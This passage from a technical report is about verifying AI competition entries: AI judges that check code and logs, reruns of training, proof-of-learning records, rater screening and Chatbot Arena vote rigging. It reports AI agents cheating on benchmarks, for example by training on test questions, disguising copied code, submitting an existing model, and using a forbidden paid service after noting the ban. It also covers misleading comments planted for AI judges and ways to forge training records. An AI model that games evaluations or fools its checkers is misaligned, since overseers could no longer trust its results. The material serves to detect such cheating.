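Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make every winning solution public. The site's rules required an open-source licence. Many hosts took this to mean that the code had to be published, but a team could license its code that way and show it only to the host.

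### Automated checks of code and logs

AI models can read code much faster than a committee can, and since 2024 several research groups have used them to look for cheating. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and checked them for cheating in two ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the agents' logs for signs that they had written predictions by hand instead of training a model, called another language model for help or tried to reach unauthorised resources. A program called Dolos compared each agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition, and any entry more than 60% similar to one of them was disqualified pending further review.

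Neither check found a confirmed violation. Chan and colleagues reviewed by hand whatever GPT-4o flagged and judged that none of it broke the rules. Organisers can't tell from this how many violations the checker missed. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to detect an agent that reuses the general strategy of a public solution but writes new code for it. They tested for this separately by rewriting the competition descriptions so that agents would not recognise the competitions. One agent won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, so it evidently wasn't relying on recognition.

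Code similarity scores also need a baseline. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares one agent's code with 1,350 real Kaggle solutions. Alongside Dolos, the researchers used a measure that matches each chunk of one program with the most similar chunk of the other. Programs written for entirely different tasks had a median similarity of 0.504 on this measure, because they share libraries and common idioms. In BASALT, where most teams extended the same starter code, the baseline would be higher still, so organisers should remove the starter code before comparing entries. A similarity check can only find copying from code the organisers have collected, so it would not catch a script that a team wrote for the contest.

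The closest setting to MineRL is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI agents submit a trained model. Each agent got a small language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours on one powerful processor. The agent was not allowed to train on the benchmark's test questions or start from any other model. Another AI agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, then read the code from each run and gave separate verdicts on the data and the model. A run that failed got the score of the model it started with.

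In an extended round of testing, this judge flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best average score, received 12 flags in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the benchmark. Other agents typed test problems into their scripts and called them "synthetic" examples. In one case Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of copied functions but left their logic and test cases unchanged. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted an existing instruction-trained model as its result and explained this in a note at the top of its script.

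Many of these agents described their own violations in comments, which made the judge's task easy. A human cheater would be unlikely to do this. Rank and colleagues warn that the judge may produce false positives and false negatives, but give no rate for either. The judge's instructions also contain two standards of proof. Under one, unclear cases count as forbidden uses of data. Under the other, the judge should report no contamination if the arguments against contamination are stronger. The judge could therefore rule either way on a case that is unclear but probably innocent.

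Panels of judges also disagree when the rules are unclear. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild an existing program without its source code. The researchers at first left internet access on and had nine AI judges review each attempt, counting it as cheating if at least five agreed. The share of attempts counted as cheating ranged from 1% for GPT-5 mini to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges disagreed mainly about whether an agent could read the source code of other software that the program depended on, when copies were already on the machine. The rules left this question open, so adding more judges wouldn't have settled it. The researchers eventually blocked the internet, which made the most common violation much harder to commit.

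*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how reliable AI judges are. It tested seven agents on three prediction tasks that each contained a shortcut. In one, the public test included the same people or devices as the training data, so an agent could look up each one's typical answer instead of learning a general pattern. A hidden test used new people or devices, where the lookup was useless. Two AI judges saw each agent's commands, final code and scores on both tests, and agreed on 93.6% of runs.

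The two judges agreed much less on the third task, in which the data was pure noise and an honest agent could only guess. One judge flagged 11.7% of those runs and the other 21.0%. Agents often read the test answers while experimenting, but the judges were told to count this as cheating only if the final solution used the answers. Organisers can expect similar disagreement wherever a rule depends on what an entry did with information it had already seen.

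A large drop in score from the public test to the hidden one can be another sign of cheating. On tasks scored by accuracy, the median drop was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be cheating and half a point for the others. About 69% of the other runs also did at least slightly worse on the hidden test, so a small drop isn't evidence of cheating. These drops don't independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges had seen both scores.

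*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a cheaper, two-stage checker for ProgramBench. First, a simple pattern search looks for things such as download commands and copied-in software. An AI model then receives the rules, a list of the submitted files and any matches, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. This would suit a MineRL contest, where the pattern search could find every file access, game call and network connection, and the model could determine what each one does.

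Before relying on such a checker, organisers should measure its errors on their own contest. They could add violations like those in the examples above to copies of the starter code and count how many the checker finds. Twenty tests would be a start, though a checker that catches all 20 could still miss up to about 14% of similar violations. Running it on untouched copies would show how often it raises false alarms.

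A team can use comments in its code to mislead an AI judge, either with a false description such as "constants computed from the official dataset" or with instructions addressed to the judge. Organisers can run the judge once on the original code, where comments may reveal careless cheating, and once with all comments removed and the functions renamed.

### Entries written by AI agents

A team can now have an AI agent build its entry unattended. If the agent cheats, the team may make a false claim without knowing it. In one of Rank and colleagues' logs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted about two and a half hours into a run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. The researchers suspect that the restriction was no longer in the limited text the model could consult. Someone who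 inspected only the finished model would not have found the violation.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In BAITBENCH, whose tasks Prasad and colleagues built to tempt agents, the judges classified 20.8% of Kimi K2.5's runs as cheating, 50.0% of GPT-5.4's and 76.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. The average across all seven agents was 57.1%. The rate also varied by task, from 16.3% on the pure-noise data to 82.5% where the same people or devices appeared in both the training and test data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a rate of 47.9% for one group of agents in a benchmark that asked them to improve published research code.

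Even a much lower rate can matter, because a team may run its agent many times. If an agent cheats in only 1% of its runs, there is a 63% chance that it cheats in at least one of 100 independent runs. The team will probably submit its highest-scoring run, and cheating tends to raise the score.

Telling the agent not to cheat may not be enough. In half their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against several kinds of shortcut. The rule lowered the cheating rate by 6.2 percentage points on average, but GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites another study, with 13 agents and 403 cheating runs, in which an explicit ban on using the public test labels removed most of the problem. A ban on one specific act may be easier for an agent to follow than a general warning, though the two studies also used different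 tasks and models.

The agent's log is often the best evidence. Prasad and colleagues examined the runs that both judges considered cheating. Six of the seven agents showed that they recognised the problem in at least 88% of their runs, for example by naming the shortcut. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no such awareness in almost half of its runs. A reviewer who finds a shortcut mentioned in the log can go straight to the relevant code, but the lack of any mention does not clear an entry.

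Organisers should therefore require the complete log of any AI agent that worked on an entry, including the team's instructions and any discarded runs. Fingerprinting the log regularly, as suggested for feedback records, would make it harder to edit afterwards. The instructions also help organisers decide how to treat the team, since they show whether the team asked for the violation, forbade it or never mentioned it.

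Organisers could publish the pattern-search stage of their checker so that every team can check its own entry for these problems before submitting. Dishonest teams would then learn which patterns to avoid, so the organisers should keep the AI judge's instructions and the planted test cases secret.

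## Retraining the agent and comparing it with the one submitted

If a team's training code produced the submitted agent, running that code again should produce an agent that behaves similarly. Two honest runs of the same code still produce different agents, so the organisers have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

### How BASALT reran an entry

Under AIcrowd's *MineRL BASALT Competition Challenge Rules* for 2022, the organisers put the training code of each likely prize winner on a machine that already held the official demonstrations and the VPT models. They removed oversized files and started the program. The machine had 12 processor cores, 56 GB of memory and a single Nvidia K80, a graphics processor then about eight years old.

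The program had up to four days to train the agents for all four tasks. In 2021, teams could choose how to divide that time among the tasks. If the program needed live feedback, it waited for one of the organisers' contractors. Shah and colleagues planned to work with each team to get its code running smoothly, because a program that works on its author's computer often fails on someone else's.

The organisers then compared the retrained agents with the submitted ones. If they judged a team's retrained agents "significantly worse", they contacted the team and disqualified it if nobody could find a legitimate reason, such as an error in the retraining. The rules didn't specify how large a difference would count, how many videos anyone would watch or whether "significantly" was meant in the statistical sense.

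In 2021 the organisers found no discrepancy that required a disqualification. This is limited reassurance, because none of the top teams had used live feedback. Shah and colleagues say this made retraining much simpler, so the hardest part of the procedure went untested. Even so, the organisers finished the evaluation only about a week before the workshop. They had scheduled two weeks for validation and recommend that future organisers leave three months between the submission deadline and the workshop.

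The 2022 contest probably tested live feedback. Milani and colleagues report that contractors connected to the training machines, and KAIROS, which won a research prize, built its method around preferences that people gave during training. But the organisers published no figures on how closely any retrained agent matched the submitted one.

### Which agent gets the score

In the final round of Diamond, teams submitted only their training code, so the organisers had no submitted agent to compare with the retrained one. In 2019 they trained each entry for six days from random weights and scored the resulting agent by its average over 100 episodes. In 2020 they allowed four days of training on a more modern processor and used 200 episodes.

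Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*, explain why they chose this design. Researchers often leave changes to their methods undocumented and choose the random seeds that give the best results. A contest that scores finished agents rewards both habits. If the organisers do the training, a team can win only with a procedure that works when someone else runs it. The organisers can also count the machine time and game frames used.

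The drawback of retraining is the machine time it takes. Houghton and colleagues planned to limit this by admitting ten teams to the final and retraining up to five entries from each. At six days per entry, that could take 300 machine-days. The 2019 final had places for 13 teams, which raises the maximum to 390. Milani and colleagues report that the results came late because every entry had to train for a fixed time on a specific system, so the organisers couldn't use faster hardware.

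Scoring retrained agents would have been even harder in BASALT. Up to 50 teams could enter the first round of judging in 2022, and retraining all their agents could have taken 200 machine-days and 500 contractor hours. Retraining only the top three takes at most 12 machine-days and 30 contractor hours, plus a little more for the other prizes.

Only BASALT's cheaper design gives teams a reason to submit false training code. It also puts an honest team under suspicion of cheating if training happens to go badly on the organisers' machine. In Diamond, a team with the same bad luck loses points, though it can submit up to five entries and count the best.

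### What a rerun can expose

Retraining the agent exposes a violation only if the violation improved the submitted agent and is missing from the submitted code and data. A violation contained in the code or data would help the retrained agent just as much.

| What the team did | Likely result of retraining |
|---|---|
| Trained the agent with different code | A worse agent, if the other code gave an advantage |
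| Trained for 20 days instead of four | A worse agent, if the extra time helped |
| Used hidden game data as a reward, then removed that line | A worse agent, if the reward helped |
| Loaded earlier weights from a file above the size cap | A worse agent or a crash, because the organisers delete the file |
| Loaded earlier weights from small files | A similar agent |
| Hid scripts in the code that runs the trained agent | A similar agent, because the same scripts run again |
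| Hid extra labels among the training data | A similar agent, because it learns from the same labels |

Guss and colleagues described the successful final-round entries in the 2020 Diamond contest as "certifiably reproducible" because the organisers had trained them from scratch. These entries included the winner, which the organisers later disqualified for breaking the rules. Whatever that team did wrong, its code had still produced a winning agent on the organisers' own machine.

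Organisers can catch small files of hidden weights by saving copies of the agent during retraining. A copy saved before the first update should play no better than an untrained network, or no better than VPT if the team built on it. A team could get around this by loading the hidden weights on the second day, so organisers should also look for sudden improvements later in the run.

Retraining may not reveal undeclared training data in a heavily scripted agent. When KAIROS replaced its 2021 agent's learned navigation with random wandering, the drop in skill rating was within the uncertainty. If the team had trained the navigation network on undeclared demonstrations, retraining it on only the declared ones might have made it slightly worse, but nobody could have seen the difference in the videos.

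For such agents, organisers should test the learned parts separately. They could give the submitted and retrained image classifiers the same 1,000 new images and measure the percentage each labels correctly. Each percentage would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and one person could label the images in an afternoon.

### How many comparisons a verdict needs

When the agents have to be judged as a whole, organisers can ask raters to compare videos of the submitted and retrained agents, as they do for the ranking. TrueSkill gives each agent a rating μ with an uncertainty σ, and predicts how often agent A beats agent B:

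P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

β describes how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Shah and colleagues report a typical uncertainty of about 0.7 for each agent in 2021. They don't give β, so the calculations here assume TrueSkill's default of 25/6, or about 4.17.

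Suppose the submitted agent is really 2 points better than the retrained one. The square root comes to 5.97, and 2 divided by 5.97 is 0.335, so the submitted agent should win about 63% of the matches that have a winner. To tell 63% from 50%, the organisers need roughly this many decisive comparisons, where p is the expected share of wins:

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p = 0.631, n is 112. Raters may call a draw, which doesn't help separate the agents. If 40% of the answers are draws, the organisers need 187 comparisons to get 112 decisive ones.

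| True gap in rating | Wins for the better agent | Decisive comparisons needed | Total if 40% are draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 57% | 442 | 737 |
| 2 points | 63% | 112 | 187 |
| 3 points | 69% | 51 | 85 |
| 5 points | 80% | 20 | 34 |

A gap of 5 points is about the difference between KAIROS's full 2021 agent and the version it trained purely by imitation. After a rerun, a few dozen comparisons can therefore reveal a violation that changed the agent that much. Smaller gaps take many more comparisons to detect. In 2022 the share of draws ranged from 28% for caves to 44% for animal pens, according to Milani and colleagues. At those rates, checking one team for a 2-point gap on all four tasks takes about 720 comparisons, and checking the top three takes about 2,160, compared with 3,049 for the whole 2022 ranking.

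In 2021 about 80% of the answers were draws, which would raise the number for a single task to 560. A retrained agent may also draw with the submitted one more often than two rival entries do, because the same code made both. Organisers could lower the 112 to 88 by testing only whether the retrained agent is worse, since nobody would disqualify a team because its retrained agent was better.

If the organisers skip the calculation and watch a few videos, they will miss most moderate gaps. With 20 decisive comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, they would detect a 2-point gap only 19% of the time. Passing such a check shows that a team's retrained agent isn't drastically worse than the one it submitted, but not that the two are equally good.

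### Why one rerun can mislead

With enough comparisons, organisers can be sure that one agent is worse than another, but not that the team cheated, because honest runs differ too. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, point out that training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same procedure end with different but equally valid weights. In reinforcement learning, an agent that happens to find a useful action early also collects better experience from then on.

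Live feedback adds another source of variation. One contractor may prefer tall waterfalls and another may care more about the view, so agents trained on their choices will learn slightly different goals. The retrained agent also makes different videos, so even the same contractor would be answering different questions.

No one has published a measurement of this variation for BASALT. As an illustration, suppose that honest runs of the same code vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 rating points, that different people giving feedback add 1 point, and that each rating has the usual uncertainty of 0.7. The gap between two honest agents then has a standard deviation of

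√(2 × (0.7² + 1.5² + 1²)) = 2.7 points

If rating uncertainty were the only source of variation, an honest team's retrained agent would appear at least 2 points worse about 2% of the time. Variation between runs raises this to 20%, and variation between the people giving feedback raises it further to 23%. Extra comparisons hardly help because they reduce only the rating uncertainty of 0.7, and even perfectly accurate ratings would lower the figure only to 22%.

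Extra reruns help more. If the organisers retrain a doubtful entry twice more and act only when all three retrained agents score at least 2 points below the submitted one, they would wrongly suspect about 6% of honest teams under the same assumptions. Most honest entries pass the first time, so few need the extra eight machine-days and 20 hours of feedback.

Organisers who don't want to assume any standard deviations can rank the agents by score. If the same process produced the submitted agent and all the retrained ones, each is equally likely to be the best. With one rerun, the submitted agent comes out ahead half the time. The organisers would need 19 reruns, or 76 machine-days, to cut the chance that an honest team's submitted agent beats every retrained one to 5%. No contest will do that for every finalist, so organisers have to decide close cases partly on other evidence, such as the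 code and logs.

Both methods assume that the team submitted a typical agent. The BASALT rules limited training to four days but didn't say whether a team could train ten times and submit the best result. In the example above, a team that did this and could identify its best agent would submit one that scored about 2.8 points above the team's average. The result of the organisers' single rerun would then look suspicious even though the code was genuine. Organisers should either forbid such selection or ask for the results of every full run, which would also show them how much the agents normally vary.

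Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that an unusual reference run can cause honest submissions to be rejected. They built tests of whether a submitted training run looks honest, each based on a single reference run by the verifier. They set the thresholds to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. When they applied these thresholds to new tests, the average rejection rates for honest runs were 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% for three kinds of network. Most of the false rejections for each kind came from one test whose reference run was atypical.

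*KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (OneRec Team, 2026) describes a large contest to train language models that recommend videos and products, where the organisers compared retrained models with submitted ones more systematically. After the semi-final, they reran each team's whole training pipeline within a 72-hour limit. They tested each retrained model five times, compared its average score with the leaderboard score, and also tried it on new test data. Before the reruns, they had saved copies of the teams' data and of any "teacher" models used to generate training examples, and they reviewed how the teams had made both.

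Testing a model five times averages out randomness in its answers but not in its training, because all five tests use the same retrained model. OneRec Team also give no threshold for an acceptable difference. Still, a repeat test costs little in that contest because a program scores almost everything, whereas Shah and colleagues estimated that human judging in BASALT would cost about $100 per submission.

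### Reference convergence points

Organisers can also compare how an agent learns, not only its final result. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how quickly computer systems can train standard networks, does this because participants have a motive to make training look faster than it is. Its organisers run a reference program many times and record how many passes through the data it needs to reach a target accuracy, which they call reference convergence points. An entry that needs significantly fewer passes fails the check, even if its final accuracy is normal.

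The repeated reference runs show how much honest training varies, which BASALT's organisers did not know. The method works because participants in the main division of MLPerf all train the same network. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) describes two other checks, used in a version for supercomputers. Scripts examine each entry's logs for rule violations, and during the review participants may rerun their own programs with a rival's settings. If a rival's unusually fast result came only from better settings, those settings should speed up other participants' programs too.

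In a contest for new methods, each entry learns at its own pace, so organisers can't compare them all with one reference learning curve. They could ask each finalist to train its entry five times and submit all five curves. The curve from the organisers' rerun should then resemble those five. For agents that imitate people, the curve could show how well the network predicts actions in demonstrations that the organisers held back. A network that secretly included trained weights would predict them suspiciously well from the beginning.

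Five runs would take a BASALT team up to 20 machine-days, more than some participants could afford, although the organisers could pay for finalists. Live feedback makes the method much less practical because each run could need ten more hours of human time. BASALT also has no programmed score to plot while an agent learns from preferences. Organisers could instead plot how often the learned reward agrees with a fixed set of human choices, but NotYourRL found that a learned reward can match most preferences without improving the agent.

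### Proof-of-learning records

A team could instead keep a record of the run that actually produced its agent. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a record as a way to settle disputes about who trained a model. The training program regularly saves the network's weights, along with the data it has used since the last save and all its settings. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the recorded steps and checks that the result is close to the next set. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition that every step must meet as

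d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

θ_i is the saved weights, x_i is the data used next and g is the training procedure. The distance d between the recorded and recalculated weights must be below ε, a small tolerance that is needed because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently each time.

Repeating only a few training steps from the same weights with the same data avoids most of the statistical trouble with retraining. Two full runs diverge, but these short reruns produce almost the same weights. The verifier needs no raters and checks the original run, including any gains that came from luck.

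The record is useful only if forging one is harder than training honestly. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) lists this as a requirement and adds that checking the record must take less computation than creating it. Jia and colleagues argued that a forger would have to do at least as much work as an honest trainer, but later attacks contradicted this. A forger can start from a finished network, invent earlier checkpoints and adjust the recorded data until each training step seems to lead to the next checkpoint. According to Nguyen and colleagues, published attacks can produce records that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires.

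The tolerance is one weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the check reduces the difference between huge numbers of weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints may pass. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes how different data can produce almost identical updates, so a BASALT team might train on undeclared demonstrations and write a record that names only the official ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 finding of "systemic vulnerabilities" in proof-of-learning and lists resistance to forgery as an unsolved problem.

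Contest organisers supply most of the data, so unlike a verifier in an ownership dispute, they can reject any record that contains an altered official image. But BASALT also let teams upload up to 30 MB of their own data, which a forger could adjust freely.

### Newer training records

SciCheck, from November 2026, makes it harder to write the record afterwards. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a fingerprint of all the checkpoints from that pass. The verifier then chooses some short segments at random and repeats them. If a share s of the run is fake and the verifier checks k segments, the chance of catching it is at least

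1 − (1 − s)^k

A verifier who checks 10 segments catches a run that is 10% fake about 65% of the time, and one who checks 29 catches it 95% of the time. These probabilities hold only if the trainer has to commit to the whole run before finding out which segments the verifier will check, because a trainer who knows that the checks are over can safely fake the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on networks with up to about 500,000 weights. Repeating ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The full method, which includes the verifier's own reference run, used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining. The spot-check caught every run with corrupted labels or tampered updates but missed 31% to 49% of the runs that were 10% fake, roughly as the formula predicts. The researchers did not test forgeries designed to pass the check.

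As described, SciCheck doesn't verify that the segments form a continuous run ending in the submitted model. This gap would matter a great deal in a contest, because a team could record an honest run and then submit a different agent, which is the substitution BASALT's retraining was meant to catch. Nguyen and colleagues say a full implementation could close the gap by checking that each segment begins where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the submitted weights.

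*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a similar idea on much larger networks. Its software runs alongside the training program and adds a signed entry to a record after every update to the weights. It also replays a random 1% of the updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one improper update is 63% when there are 100 of them and 95% when there are 300. The software slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 on language models with up to two billion weights.

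The team would bear most of this overhead, not the organisers. At that rate, a four-day run would take up to about 18 hours longer, and the organisers could check the resulting record without a full rerun. However, the software runs on a computer that the team controls, so Liu and Sharma have to assume that the team can't alter or imitate the scrambled program that signs the record. If a team could, the organisers couldn't trust its record.

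A zero-knowledge proof of training would not depend on that assumption. It certifies mathematically that a computation followed certain steps, and it can keep the data and weights private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model, because it is long, often random and far more complex. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second to prove each update for a network with ten million weights. At that speed, proving a million updates would take more than 11 days, nearly three times BASALT's training limit.

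### Checking a run that used live feedback

These methods treat human answers differently. The costs below are for one BASALT entry where the contest limits allow an estimate.

| Method | Cost | Live human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One rerun | Up to 4 machine-days and 10 hours of feedback | Possible, but new people give new answers |
| Three reruns | Up to 12 machine-days and 30 hours | Possible, and shows some of the variation |
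| Five learning curves from the team | Up to 20 machine-days and 50 hours | Expensive, with no programmed score to plot |
| SciCheck | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining in its tests | Could replay recorded answers, but nobody has tested this |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more training time | Could replay recorded answers, but nobody has tested this |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Probably longer than the training itself | Could treat answers as data, but is too slow |

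A training program uses a person's choice between two clips as data, so a record that includes the clips and the answers would let organisers repeat the updates without asking anyone again. That would remove the variation between contractors and the hours of waiting for them. But the record would show only that these answers led to these weights, not that a person gave the answers or that the agent made the clips by playing Minecraft.

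Organisers could use some of the contractors' ten hours to check the answers directly. They would pick 300 recorded pairs of clips at random and ask two contractors to judge each pair without seeing the original choice. At 30 seconds per answer, this takes five hours. If the contractors agree with each other 75% of the time but with the recorded answers only 55% of the time, the team needs to explain where its answers came from. Similar rates of agreement would show that the recorded answers resemble those people give, though an AI model that predicts human preferences well could also pass this test.

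## Keeping the human judging honest

In BASALT, only human judgements determine the score. Someone who controls enough of them can win with an ordinary agent, and none of the checks on code or training would reveal the manipulation.

### From comparisons to a score

TrueSkill gives every agent the same starting rating, by default 25, with an uncertainty σ of 8.33. If agent A then beats agent B, A's new rating is

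μ_A + (σ_A² / c) × φ(t) / Φ(t)

and B's rating falls in the same way. Here c is √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²), the square root from the formula for predicting wins, and t is the gap between the two old ratings divided by c. Φ comes from the same formula, and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. The uncertainties shrink after each match, and a draw moves the two ratings closer together.

The fraction φ(t)/Φ(t) is 0.80 when the agents have equal ratings. It drops to 0.29 if A was the favourite by t = 1 and rises to 1.53 if A was the underdog at t = −1, so an upset at that gap moves the ratings about five times as far as the expected result. With the default settings, an agent's first win over an equal adds 4.2 points. Once both uncertainties fall to 0.7, the typical figure in 2021, such a win adds only 0.07. A few dishonest votes can therefore distort a leaderboard early on, but changing a final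 ranking takes many more.

Before averaging the four tasks, the organisers put the ratings on a common scale. For each task, they subtract the average rating μ of all the agents and divide by the standard deviation σ of those ratings, but never by less than 1:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Dividing by σ stops a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the result. But if all the agents behave almost identically on a task, σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns chance differences into large ones. Shah and colleagues set the minimum of 1 to prevent this.

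This minimum mattered a lot in the 2021 results. The house-building ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.09 points, far below the uncertainty of each rating. The proposal had described ordinary normalisation, without a minimum, which would have multiplied the differences between these ratings by 11. The second column of scores below is recalculated from the published ones.

| Team | Published score | Score without the minimum |
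|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Without the minimum, KAIROS would have finished fourth instead of first, and mina would have overtaken it largely because of a house-building score that was mostly noise. The minimum was a sensible choice, but organisers should publish the exact formula before judging begins so that no team can suspect them of choosing it to suit the result.

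### Contestants as raters

Paying contractors to judge every submission throughout the contest would have cost too much. Shah and colleagues proposed a public leaderboard on which anyone could compare two agents. From its second submission onwards, each team had to compare other teams' agents, which the organisers expected to take one or two hours. They also offered five lottery prizes to people who contributed comparisons.

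Contestants who judged each other's agents had a reason to mark strong rivals down. A team could do so even in a match between two other teams, by always choosing the weaker agent. Honest contestants also had an incentive to rush through the comparisons so that they could submit. The organisers planned to use the public leaderboard to choose finalists if they could not afford to judge every entry. Only paid contractors supplied the judgements for the final scores.

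The order on the final leaderboard was completely different from the public one. Shah and colleagues attribute this to too few evaluations, not cheating, and a rough calculation supports them. After ten comparisons, an agent's win rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, or about 2.4 TrueSkill points. On three of the four tasks, the final ratings had a standard deviation of less than 1 point, so honest votes alone could easily have produced the wrong order. But such a noisy leaderboard would also hide deliberate downvoting. The organisers recommend making a public leaderboard accurate or removing it.

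Using contractors removes the obvious conflict of interest but concentrates power in a few people. The 2021 retrospective thanks eight people for the comparisons that decided the winners. If one of them gave an eighth of the answers and always favoured an agent that would otherwise break even, that agent's win rate would rise from 50% to 56%, counting a draw as half a win. That is worth about 0.9 TrueSkill points. On a single task with a divisor of 1, it would add roughly 0.2 to the team's final score, more than the 0.06 that separated first place from second.

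### Screening paid raters

In 2022, the organisers spread the judging over 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The most active of them gave about 10% of the answers, according to Milani and colleagues. To qualify, workers needed at least 10,000 completed tasks on the platform and a 99% acceptance rate. They also had to pass a short test about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt the player.

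In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues report that these raters chose the better player or a draw and answered specific questions, such as whether the player had created a waterfall and which player took a better picture. They also had to justify their choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers read the justifications and removed answers with duplicated or irrelevant text. They discarded 417 answers, or 12%, and kept 3,049.

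The organizers found the written justifications very helpful for this filtering and recommend them to other contests. But they collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2023, when few workers had access to a language model that could write a plausible justification. A worker can now use one to write 100 relevant characters without watching either video.

The pay also rewarded speed. Workers received $3.75 per comparison, which the organisers expected to take 15 minutes. They took just over five minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. House-building comparisons averaged a little over six minutes, although two full-length episodes last 24 minutes. Some agents may have ended their episodes early, but raters probably skipped parts of many videos. That doesn't make their answers wrong, since some failures, such as an agent getting stuck in a pond, are obvious within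 a minute.

Organisers can check attention more directly by planting comparisons with an obvious answer. The 2022 contest had suitable videos of two expert human players and of an agent that pressed keys at random. A rater who picks left, right or draw at random has a 0.4% chance of choosing the expert five times in a row. Milani and colleagues recommend a similar check on the whole dataset, where the random agent should do badly on every question except which player did the least damage.

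The share of draws fell from 80% in 2021 to less than half in 2022, which made the judging more informative but doesn't show that the new raters were more careful. Milani and colleagues note that the change of platform may explain the drop. The agents had also improved, and the two human players and the random agent made some comparisons easy. At least one of these three players appears in a third of all possible pairings among the 17 players in the published data.

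### What raters can see in a video

To judge the 2021 human-likeness prize, raters compared pairs of videos as usual but chose the agent that behaved more like a person. The prize went to KAIROS, a partly scripted agent.

Raters can judge only how the behaviour looks. In 2022 they answered the human-likeness question in every comparison, and one explained an overall choice by writing that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". That rater seems to have treated incompetence as a sign of a machine. A good script would look human by this standard, and an agent secretly steered by a person would look even more human.

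Teams can also tune an agent to please the raters. Shah and colleagues accepted this in the proposal, writing that participants "should be optimizing for how the raters will judge their agents". Pleasing the raters is close to the main purpose of a contest on learning what people want, but it becomes a problem when raters overlook something that matters, such as damage to a village early in a long video.

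Specific questions make such oversights less likely. They also show what an agent is good at, which an overall vote can hide. For example, GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but raters found the locations it chose and the pictures it took much worse.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed studies of dishonest judging come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. It calculates the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula KAIROS used in 2022 to learn from preferences.

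Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this protection is weak. The researchers asked 22 models the same questions many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen questions, the classifier could tell whether an answer came from a particular model more than 95% of the time. An attacker can therefore keep asking questions until the target model appears, then vote for it.

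The researchers simulated this attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. Raising a top-five model by one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and the attacker had to ask about 206,000 questions because the target appeared rarely. A model in 129th place needed only 381 votes to rise four places. Chatbot Arena's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

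Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack that uses every match. Suppose the target is just below model X in the ranking. When X meets model Y, the attacker votes for Y, which lowers X's score and helps the target pass it. In a simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, this raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the target's own matches. The attack worked even when the target never appeared in a match. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a ranking. They count a vote in every match, so their figures are comparable with the 206,000 questions above, not with the 3,127 votes.

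The two studies tested several ways of detecting or removing rigged votes.

| Defence | Result in simulation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend voters who give the same answer 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from an attack that abstains unless the target appears | The attacker can vary the other votes |
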